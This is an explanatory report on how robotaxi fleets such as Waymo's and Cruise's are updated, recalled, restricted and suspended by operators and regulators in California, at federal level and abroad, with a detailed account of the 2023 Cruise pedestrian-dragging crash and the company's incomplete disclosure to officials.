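# Fleet-wide shutdown powers and correlated failure in centrally updated AI systems

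## How a centrally updated fleet is run, changed and stopped

A robotaxi is a taxi without a human driver. Sensors and a computer in the car do the driving, and engineers and regulators call this hardware, together with its software, an automated driving system. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It had 4,488 driverless cars in late November 2026, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). All the deployed copies of one AI system that a single company runs or updates make up a fleet, and that company is the fleet's operator. (California's rules call the operator the manufacturer, even where another firm, such as Jaguar, built the car.)

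An operator that can change every car in a fleet can also stop them all. Shutdown power is the legal or technical ability to stop all or much of a fleet at once, or to bar it from some uses. A court can take away one bad driver's licence, but nobody can stop every human driver in California who misreads traffic cones. A robotaxi fleet with that fault can be stopped or restricted all at once. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

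Companies that run AI models on their own servers have a similar power over those models. Robotaxis are useful for studying this power, partly because US operators must file a dated account with the federal government when they find a safety defect.

### One trip

When a passenger in Phoenix orders a ride in an app, a dispatch service on the operator's servers picks a nearby car and sends it the pick-up point and destination over a mobile network. The car plans its route on a detailed map that the operator has prepared. The onboard software then detects what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do next, and sets a path and a speed. All of this runs on the car's own computer, because a car that had to wait for a distant server before braking would be dangerous if it lost its signal.

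The route has to stay inside the operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself. A car may be fit for city streets but not freeways, or for drizzle but not dense fog.

When a self-driving car comes to a construction site with cones in an odd pattern, its software can request help from remote assistance, the human staff who respond to a vehicle's requests or guide it from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes roughly this process. A staff member looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected, then confirms which lane the cones close. In the hardest cases, the staff member proposes a path. The onboard software checks the answer against its own data and may reject it.

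According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The connection is fast, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad. But nobody watches a given car continuously, and staff respond when a request comes in. This works better for minor problems, such as confusing traffic cones, than for an emergency that the software has failed to notice. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to the same weakness in situations where a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

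Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to an investigation by Senator Markey's office. All seven companies in the investigation refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help.

If the software finds no safe way to continue, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Ideally it stops in a parking space, but it may have to stop in a traffic lane. Often it then drives on by itself. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) uses "stop" for a temporary, recoverable halt and "stranding" for one that ends with someone going out to retrieve the vehicle.

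Each car has its own sensors, computer and copy of the driving software and map, but the whole fleet shares a dispatch service, a master map, remote staff and a process for approving new software. A flaw in the driving software is present in every car but shows up only in those that meet the conditions that trigger it. A problem with a shared part can disrupt even cars whose own software is working as designed. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to staff at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion, as Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

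### One software change

Operators usually change a fleet's behaviour by over-the-air update, a software change sent to the vehicles over a network. A fault in Waymo's fleet in the autumn of 2025 shows the stages of such a change. The dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

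American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's software did this, and it also had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could, for the first time, classify itself as an obstruction to that bus and drive on to clear the way.

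The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove past its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but engineers only later recognised it as the first known case. In October they noticed that such events were becoming more common, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send the correction out as a hotfix, without waiting for the next scheduled release. After testing, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault and 12 traffic citations, the last of them on 14 November, during the rollout.

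Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December. A recall is the formal process for remedying a safety defect, and with an ordinary car, the owner gets a letter and takes the car to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and had already installed the new software on all of them, so the recall only documented a completed fix.

Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe how the company reviews a normal software release before it reaches the road. Reviewers judge the release against twelve criteria, none of which outranks the others. Some concern performance, including how well the software avoids simulated collisions that other road users start, how its predicted crash rate compares with a human benchmark, how often it stops where it shouldn't, and whether it obeys traffic rules. Others concern process, such as whether the engineers have finished their hazard analyses. The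 specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the Safety Board for a final decision. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how hard the criteria are to meet.

When the board approves a release, it also decides how the release goes out. It can cap the miles the fleet may drive on it, give more of those miles to cities the company knows well, and exclude difficult conditions. Most importantly, it can require a staged rollout, in which the update goes to a small part of the fleet first and to more of it if no fault appears. Staging also delays corrections, and cars still waiting for one keep driving with the old fault. Waymo's school-bus hotfix took 12 days. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), an earlier release that reduced collisions with gates and chains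 took from 7 November to 26 December 2024 to reach the whole fleet, which then had only 1,212 affected cars. Staging doesn't catch every fault, and the first known school-bus event came after the faulty release had already been widely deployed.

Instead of issuing a new version, an operator can roll the fleet back to earlier software, which engineers already know from its behaviour on the road. A rollback would presumably have worked in the school-bus case, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but it would also have undone any other improvements in that release. Waymo fixed the fault in a new version instead.

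Rolling back an update doesn't help when earlier versions have the same fault. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and drove in. The resulting recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no sound version to return to. Instead, that same day it changed the maps and weather controls for all 3,791 affected cars to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report. An operator can thus keep its fleet out of a dangerous situation within hours, long before it can update the software to handle it.

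### Ways to stop a fleet, from mild to severe

"Stopping the fleet" can mean anything from closing a street to shutting down a business. The types of stop below are ordered by how much service they remove and how hard it is to restore.

| Kind of stop | What happens | Does it need a working data link? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | Cars route around a zone and serve the rest of the city | Yes, to tell cars already on the road |
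| Drop a road type | Cars keep working but stay off freeways, for example | Yes, to deliver the new limit; not afterwards |
| Pause a city | The dispatch service gives out no new rides there | Not for parked cars; yes for cars under way |
| Pull over | Cars on the road find a place to stop | Yes for a fleet-wide command; no for a car that stops by itself |
| Return to depot | Cars leave the streets altogether | Yes if they drive back on command; no if staff collect them |
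| Lose the permit | The operator may no longer run the service | Not for the order to bind the company; yes to call in cars still out |

The two mildest kinds are restrictions, orders that limit where, when or how a fleet may run. An operator can restrict its own fleet, as Waymo did over the floods, or an authority can restrict it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a restriction of the smallest size, in which local emergency officials may declare a temporary "do not enter" zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of.

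California's freeway order of 11 November 2026 was also a restriction, and a much larger one. It rested on a finding of imminent hazard, which lets the state restrict or suspend a fleet immediately and without notice. Rides on ordinary streets continued. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This was the second time that year that Waymo's freeway rides in California had been halted.

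The three middle kinds often happen in sequence. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. The last kind is a suspension, an order that withdraws permission to operate until the authority lifts it.

The location of the parts explains the right-hand column of the table. A car can stop without the data link because the software that stops it is on board. The link lets the operator choose which cars stop, where, and in what order. If it fails, the operator can still refuse to send out more cars, but it cannot direct those already on the road to a sensible place to park. How severe a stop is for the business is a poor guide to its effect on the street, since losing a permit while every car is in the depot blocks no traffic, while a few hundred cars pulling over at once may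 block a lot.

### Why copies fail together

Human drivers make many mistakes, but mostly independently of one another. One is tired, another is looking at a phone, and a third doesn't know how to merge. Correcting one driver doesn't correct the others, and one driver's bad habits don't spread overnight to thousands more.

Copies of one program share the same priorities and blind spots, so similar conditions can make many of them fail in the same way. On 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in five separate events. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or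 both.

This is correlated failure, meaning that copies fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. They need not all fail at once. Cars arrive from different angles, in different light and behind different trucks, and most of them may get through. Human errors can be correlated too, since black ice or a badly placed sign can cause many drivers to make errors on the same morning. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), a paper about AI models in general, argues that to say systems fail together "too much", one must first decide how much agreement to expect from independent ones. For the Bay Area events, that would require knowing how many Waymo cars passed the same cones correctly and how many human drivers did not, but the recall report gives neither figure.

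The reliance of many users or machines on the same system or component is usually called monoculture. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against judging algorithmic monoculture by that analogy alone. The warning is fair because a centrally updated fleet, unlike a field of wheat, can be corrected overnight.

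Using different software also prevents simultaneous failures less than one might hope. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes experiments, sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry among others, on programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, apparently because cases that were hard for one team tended to be hard for the others. A city with three rival robotaxi companies would probably have fewer simultaneous failures than a city with one, but it would still have some.

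People who accept all of this still disagree about what should be done. One view is that public authorities must be able to stop a whole fleet, because a fault in one car may well be a fault in all of them and the operator loses money whenever the cars stand still. Another is that operators should fix faults by update and keep the fleet running, since they can send a fix to every car within days over the same network that spread the fault. A third is that the shared software and central control are themselves the danger, because one error or command can stop thousands of cars. A fourth is that an official, a company or an intruder will abuse the power to stop a fleet, so strict limits on its use matter as much as the power itself.

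## Who can stop a fleet, and on what grounds

In California, several bodies can stop some or all of a driverless fleet. The operator can act within a day without permission. The state needs a legal ground, and for some grounds it must also wait 30 days. A local emergency official can have driverless cars cleared from a few streets in minutes. The federal agency that oversees recalls can force a company to fix its cars, but it usually can't order them off the road.

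### The operator

A recall report that NHTSA published in the summer of 2026 records how Waymo twice stopped part of its own fleet. The first construction-zone event in Phoenix came on 11 April. The day after the five events of 19 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which had ordered the school-bus hotfix the previous autumn, began a series of meetings. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes that helped the cars notice and respond to closures.

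Those changes did not prevent the Bay Area events of 18 May. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

The Safety Board reviewed the problem later, on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June, presumably with cars that already had the new version.

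The committee could take cars off freeways before anybody knew what was wrong with them, and the board took another 20 days to decide that the fault called for a recall. That division of labour seems sensible, because a temporary stop needs only a suspicion, while a recall report has to describe a defect and its remedy. The committee began meeting after five events in one day, more than a week after the first event. But the report gives no threshold for a stop, so an outsider can't tell whether four events in a day would have been enough.

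The operator can also stop more of the fleet than anyone else can. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that California's freeway order of November 2026 covered only two of the five operating areas where Waymo allowed freeway driving. Waymo's own pause covered all five, and Waymo alone decides when to end it in the three areas outside the order.

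### California's Department of Motor Vehicles

A company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to run a commercial driverless service in California. The permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A California State Assembly paper listed 36 companies permitted to test with a driver on board and six permitted to test without one. It listed Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company then holding a deployment permit, so an order against that permit could have ended commercial driverless service in the state.

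The current rules date from 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the full text for deployed vehicles. Under Section 228.22, the department can cut the number of cars a company runs each day in an area, shrink the operational design domain, shorten the hours of service, or require a test driver or support worker in each car. For a company with thousands of driverless cars and no drivers, the last restriction would come close to a full shutdown.

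Section 228.24 deals mainly with suspension and has two lists of grounds. The department must give the company 30 days' written notice for the ten grounds on the first list. Those ten include inadequate insurance, misleading information in an application, failure to answer a request for information on time, and any breach of the deployment rules. A broad ground also covers operations that pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death.

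The department can immediately take away a company's permit on any of the nine grounds on the second list, such as deploying autonomous functions the company never disclosed or misrepresenting safety information. The most important ground is the department's finding that the deployment poses an imminent hazard. On the same finding, the department can instead impose an immediate restriction under section 228.22, the milder step it took over Waymo's freeway driving in November.

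The fleet must therefore stop the same day if officials call a danger imminent, but it can stay on the road for another month if they call it unreasonable. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

The imminent-hazard ground replaced an older one, under which the DMV could act at once if it found that a manufacturer's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The older rules were in force when the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023. The new wording is narrower in one way, because officials might well call a fleet unsafe if it crashed slightly more often than human drivers do, but they would have trouble calling it an imminent hazard. They would probably have to use the 30-day route for such a fleet.

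In another way the new wording is broader, because it covers the deployment and not just the vehicles. If the dispatch service kept sending cars into a flooded district, or an operator had too few remote staff to free its stranded cars, the deployment could be a hazard even if each car drove as designed.

Section 228.22 governs deployed fleets, but its power of immediate restriction depends on whether the company's *testing* poses an imminent hazard. The wording looks like a leftover from the parallel rules for test vehicles, and a company might try to use it to challenge a restriction.

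### A federal recall as grounds for a state suspension

An open federal recall of the automated driving system is another ground for immediate suspension, and it does not require the department to make its own finding of danger. The suspension can cover only the recalled vehicles. That limit would protect most owners of an ordinary car model with a bad batch of brakes, but it gives much less protection to a fleet whose vehicles share the same software. Waymo's freeway recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the company estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

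Whether the department could use this ground depends on whether an operator decides on a recall before or after it updates its cars. In the school-bus case, Waymo had updated every car two weeks before it decided on a recall, so there were no unrepaired vehicles to suspend. But in the freeway case, the last update came three weeks after the board's decision. In the flooding case, Waymo filed its report before it had a final remedy, and as the rule is worded, the DMV could have suspended the affected cars in California in the meantime.

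Under this rule, a company can avoid an immediate suspension of its fleet by repairing a defect before reporting it, which gives it some incentive to delay the report. Federal deadlines limit that delay because they run from when the company determines that a defect exists. The word "may" in the rule also makes suspension discretionary, and the department has good reason to be lenient with companies that report promptly.

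### What the state sees, and what it leaves to the operator

The DMV relies partly on reports from police, other agencies and the public to learn of hazards. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand information about an incident after a credible report from another agency or the public, or one on a "publicly accessible" platform, so a bystander's video can start an inquiry.

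The state has much less say over software. An operator must get its permit amended before it adds an area or type of road, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or starts driving in conditions that its permit excludes. A new software version alone does not require an amendment. The California DMV had proposed that companies submit a modified safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe, within ten business days of a change. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV dropped the idea after companies objected that nobody knew which changes were "material" and that reporting them all would be a burden. It can still request the safety case at any time.

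Today, a company would probably not need DMV approval for a release like the one that caused the school-bus fault, because that release added no new city or type of road. The state can stop the fleet after a fault appears, but it has no routine opportunity to block such an update beforehand.

The department also cannot shut down a fleet itself. After a suspension, the company must "cease all further deployments" of the affected vehicles with the affected feature turned on, and the company sends the commands. The rule sets no deadline in minutes or hours and does not specify whether a car carrying a passenger may finish its trip. The department lifts the order when it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies. A company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime.

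Courts could change these arrangements. In August 2026 the Teamsters (2026), the union that represents many truck drivers, sued in Alameda Superior Court to have the state repeal its rules for driverless heavy trucks, arguing that the DMV adopted them through a flawed process. A win would keep these trucks off the road without any finding about how a particular truck drives.

### The Public Utilities Commission

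A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive and from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdiction over driverless cars as overlapping. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the Commission's requirements.

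A service needs both permissions to expand. The DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but the company still needed the Commission's approval to open in San Diego, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. If the Commission alone withdrew its permission, the taxi business would end, but the cars could still drive around empty under their DMV permit. A DMV suspension takes the cars out of service, which also stops the taxi business.

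Cities have neither power. In August 2023 the Commission let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco without restriction. The city asked it to reconsider in September and had received no decision by late October. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously on 14 September 2026 to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate.

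### Emergency messages

Local officials do have one power over a fleet, the fastest held by any public body in California. During a fire, a shooting or a burst gas main, an emergency response official can send the operator an emergency geofencing message, an electronic message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This part of the rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

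The operator has two minutes to send the instruction, but the cars may take much longer to leave, for example if one is stuck behind a fire engine. An earlier draft of the rule went further. Companies complained that it demanded more than the 2024 statute on which it is based, and the California DMV agreed and changed the wording to match the statute. In its public announcement, which is stricter in tone, the DMV says a company can face a restriction or suspension if its cars enter or stay in the zone, depending on the circumstances. An operator that sent the instruction on time would presumably have met the two-minute duty even if its cars failed to follow it, but it would still have to explain the failure.

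The message must state how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official can extend it. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, an official who wants to use the system must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a fire department that has never given notice can't start sending these messages on the night of a fire.

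The rules also require a dedicated emergency phone line that remote staff answer within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise a driverless car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. This works for one car blocking a hydrant, but an area-wide message is more useful when fifty cars are heading towards the same fire.

### Cars that private people own

Waymo can easily stop its cars because it owns them. California's rules also cover self-driving cars sold or leased to the public, and they give the manufacturer some continuing control over those cars.

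The manufacturer must not let the driving system in such a car operate on public roads until the car has installed every available update that the manufacturer has fully validated and released. In effect, the manufacturer must be able to lock the driving system in a car it doesn't own. An owner who leaves the car for a month in an underground garage with no signal may have to wait for it to download and install an update before it can drive itself. If the car has a steering wheel, the owner can drive it by hand in the meantime.

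This rule applies only to cars that someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases. A private owner's car must have the new version before it drives, while a robotaxi operator can keep cars on the road as they wait for a correction, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since an update arguably isn't "available" to a car until its turn in the rollout. Still, the stricter rule covers the cars whose manufacturer has less control over when they connect.

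The owner's use of the driving system also depends on the manufacturer's permit. The company must explain this to buyers, and if the state suspends, revokes or restricts the permit, the company must tell every affected owner why. A company can also surrender its permit, so if it left the business, customers might lose the self-driving feature even though nothing was wrong with their cars.

### The federal road safety agency

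NHTSA's main power is over safety defects, under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A company that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must report it within five working days and provide a free remedy. If the company disputes the defect, NHTSA can investigate, demand documents, issue an initial decision, hear the company's answer and then order a recall, which the company can contest in court. Companies file most recalls themselves without an order, often after pressure from the agency.

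A recall order requires the company to remedy the defect but doesn't require anybody to stop driving in the meantime. Owners of some older cars with dangerous Takata airbags received urgent "do not drive" warnings, which they could legally ignore. The government can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company, but only if the company violates the Act.

NHTSA has no general power to take a fleet off the road at once. Its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of 2016 discussed a possible new authority to make manufacturers act immediately against imminent hazards. Congress would have had to grant that authority, and it did not take up the suggestion at the time.

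NHTSA can act quickly against vehicles that need its special permission to be on the road. In February 2020, a passenger fell from a seat when a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly. NHTSA suspended passenger service in ten states on shuttles from the same maker, the French company EasyMile. It could do so because the shuttles didn't meet ordinary federal vehicle standards and ran under an exemption with conditions. Waymo's Jaguars don't depend on such an exemption because they started out as ordinary production cars with steering wheels and pedals.

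A separate federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, can order a trucking company out of service over an imminent hazard. In California, such an order is grounds for immediately suspending the company's permit for driverless trucks.

NHTSA can establish that an entire national robotaxi fleet has a defect, but it can't promptly stop the fleet. California can, but only within the state. The open-recall ground lets a state act on a recall by suspending the company's permit, but only if the state requires one.

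### Texas, Britain and China

Until 2026 Texas did not require a state permit for driverless vehicles. A 2017 law allowed them on the road if they met basic conditions, such as being insured and able to obey traffic law, and barred cities from regulating them. Senate Bill 2807, which became law in 2025, requires commercial driverless vehicles to have a state authorisation. To get one, a company certifies that its vehicles can follow traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and it files a plan for police and firefighters. Authorisation is easier to get than in California, which requires at least 50,000 test miles at each of two testing stages for a light vehicle, while Texas sets no minimum. But Texas, like California, can now take away a company's permission to operate. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict an authorisation if it finds that the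 vehicles endanger the public.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attaches the main permission to the vehicle. The transport secretary authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them, and a company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Because an authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, one decision could affect both private cars and taxi fleets. California's rules similarly affect private owners through the manufacturer's permit.

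The Act creates a separate permit for passenger services, and the local taxi-licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi. San Diego's council was asking for roughly this kind of local consent. The government planned to open these permits to pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no vehicle had an authorisation that could be suspended in late 2026.

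Robotaxis in China operate mainly under city permits, within guidelines set by national ministries. Shenzhen and Beijing also have their own regulations on automated driving. A company usually moves from testing to demonstration rides and then to paid service, and its permit covers particular vehicles in a particular zone. City authorities can halt a programme after a serious crash or traffic offence, or if they find a major safety risk. One city's order doesn't stop the company's cars in other cities, even if they run the same software. The national ministries can withhold permits nationwide, as they did in the permit freeze of 2026.

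The table compares these powers. "Reach" means the largest group of vehicles that one decision can cover.

| Holder | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Who can lift the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (Waymo's Field Safety Committee) | Its own judgement; no published threshold | Within a day in May 2026 | The whole fleet, in every state | The operator |
| California DMV, with notice | Ten grounds, including unreasonable risk | 30 days | All vehicles under the permit, in California | The DMV |
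| California DMV, immediate | Nine grounds, including imminent hazard and an open recall | At once | The same; for a recall, only the recalled vehicles | The DMV |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Its own rules on carrying passengers for hire | Set by its own procedures | Passenger service in California, not the driving itself | The Commission |
| Local emergency official | An emergency | The operator must instruct its fleet within two minutes | The marked area | The official; otherwise it ends when the set time runs out |
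| NHTSA, by recall | A safety defect | Slow if the company resists | All affected vehicles in the US, but only to remedy them | Does not apply, since a recall does not stop the vehicles |
| NHTSA, by exemption | Safety concerns about an exempted vehicle | Can be immediate | Vehicles that run under the exemption | NHTSA |
| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | A finding that the vehicles endanger the public | By notice to the company | Commercial driverless vehicles under the authorisation, in Texas | The department |
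| UK transport secretary (full system planned for late 2027) | For example, a vehicle that no longer drives safely and legally | By notice to the company | All vehicles under the authorisation, in Great Britain | The secretary |
| Chinese city authority | A serious crash, a serious traffic offence or a major safety risk | By order to the company | The company's permitted vehicles in that city | The city authority |

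## The view that public authorities must be able to stop a whole fleet

The case for letting a public body stop a whole fleet rests on three claims. A defect in shared software is present in every car. The company that would otherwise decide whether to stop holds the evidence and earns money by keeping the cars running. And the people on the street never agreed to take the risk.

California's DMV relied on the first claim in October 2023, after a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. In its suspension order, the department generalized from that car to the whole fleet, writing that "Cruise's vehicles may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian (California DMV, 2023). The car was operating under Cruise's permit for commercial service, but the department also suspended the permit for driverless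 testing because it feared that the test cars had the same fault.

The claim about evidence starts from the fact that a driverless car has no driver for the police to question, and the operator has the recordings, the software and the engineers who can interpret them. Two weeks after the crash, a California Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to tell officials things they hadn't asked about. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told the local broadcaster KQED that the city needed "real accountability" from the company.

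A different kind of argument rests on consent, since passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi but pedestrians and cyclists can't avoid sharing the street with one. San Francisco's government couldn't refuse on their behalf, because the state makes that decision. City Attorney Chiu's office complained that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. On the day of the suspension, it said it supported the technology but wanted the state to set safety requirements first and let the fleets grow in steps. Peter Finn, a regional leader of the Teamsters union, went further and told reporters that regulators should make sure such systems are safe "before they are introduced to the general public".

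The Teamsters also want to protect drivers' jobs, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Its weakness is that pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, including tired and drunk ones. Instead, a public authority licenses drivers and can take their licences away, and the consent argument is strongest as a case for treating fleets the same way. It doesn't establish how dangerous a fleet must be before the authority stops it. Finn also asks for more than a shutdown power can deliver, since authorities tend to use that power after a car has hurt somebody.

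### A smaller fleet first

California tried a milder measure about six weeks before the dragging, after two Cruise cars crashed on the night of 17 August 2023. One entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing with its lights and siren on. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe.

The DMV responded by having Cruise halve its active fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Hull (2023) reported that officials had "ordered" the cut, but in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*, the department said it had "requested" it, pending an investigation and corrective action. In KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, the department added that Cruise had agreed. The wording probably made little practical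 difference, because a company that hopes to expand has good reason to accept a request from the agency that can suspend it.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, describes the cap as a sort of probation. He writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise kept growing within the cap and planned to open in Los Angeles and other cities. Halving the number of cars on the road would have roughly halved Cruise's encounters with fire engines and pedestrians, but it wouldn't have changed how a car behaved in any one of them.

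### The collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. The timings below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman took them from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise filed both with the state's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

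| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her |
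| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her |
| +8.8 | The car comes to its final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later wrote that its car had "unavoidably struck" the woman. That is fair by the standards of a human driver but doubtful for a computer. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking the moment she entered its lane. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It apparently had no way to represent two other road users hitting each other, so the car kept accelerating.

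The Cruise car, not the Nissan, dragged the woman. After running her over, it stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a hit from the side, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition. The car then moved off at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but the woman's body made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because its software treated the slip as a problem with the vehicle.

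Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. A side camera captured the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software failed to classify them. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

The Cruise case supports the claim that every car has the same defect. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that 100% of its 950 driverless systems had the fault, and that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove ten million miles a year would average one such crash every one to ten years. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when the first one happened, so the true rate may be closer to one in 10 million miles, though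 a single crash is weak evidence.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted in the company's internal chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about it by the time Cruise began briefing officials at 10:05. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, taken from nine of the car's cameras, and then answer questions. Cruise staff never mentioned the dragging in the morning briefings for the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. A bad internet connection interrupted the video, and the officials didn't ask about it.

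How much of the video the DMV saw on 3 October is still in dispute. The department wrote in its order that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but the firm couldn't prove it. It had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. According to its report for Cruise, when the company showed the DMV a longer six-camera video on 13 October, an official objected that this wasn't the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That supports Cruise, because it means the department had probably seen some of the right video on 3 October, though perhaps not the part with the dragging.

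On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise gave its clearest briefing to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who had no power to stop its cars. The video played without trouble. When a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, Cruise confirmed that it had and replayed the video up to six times. The DMV wrote that it learned of the second movement only from another government agency.

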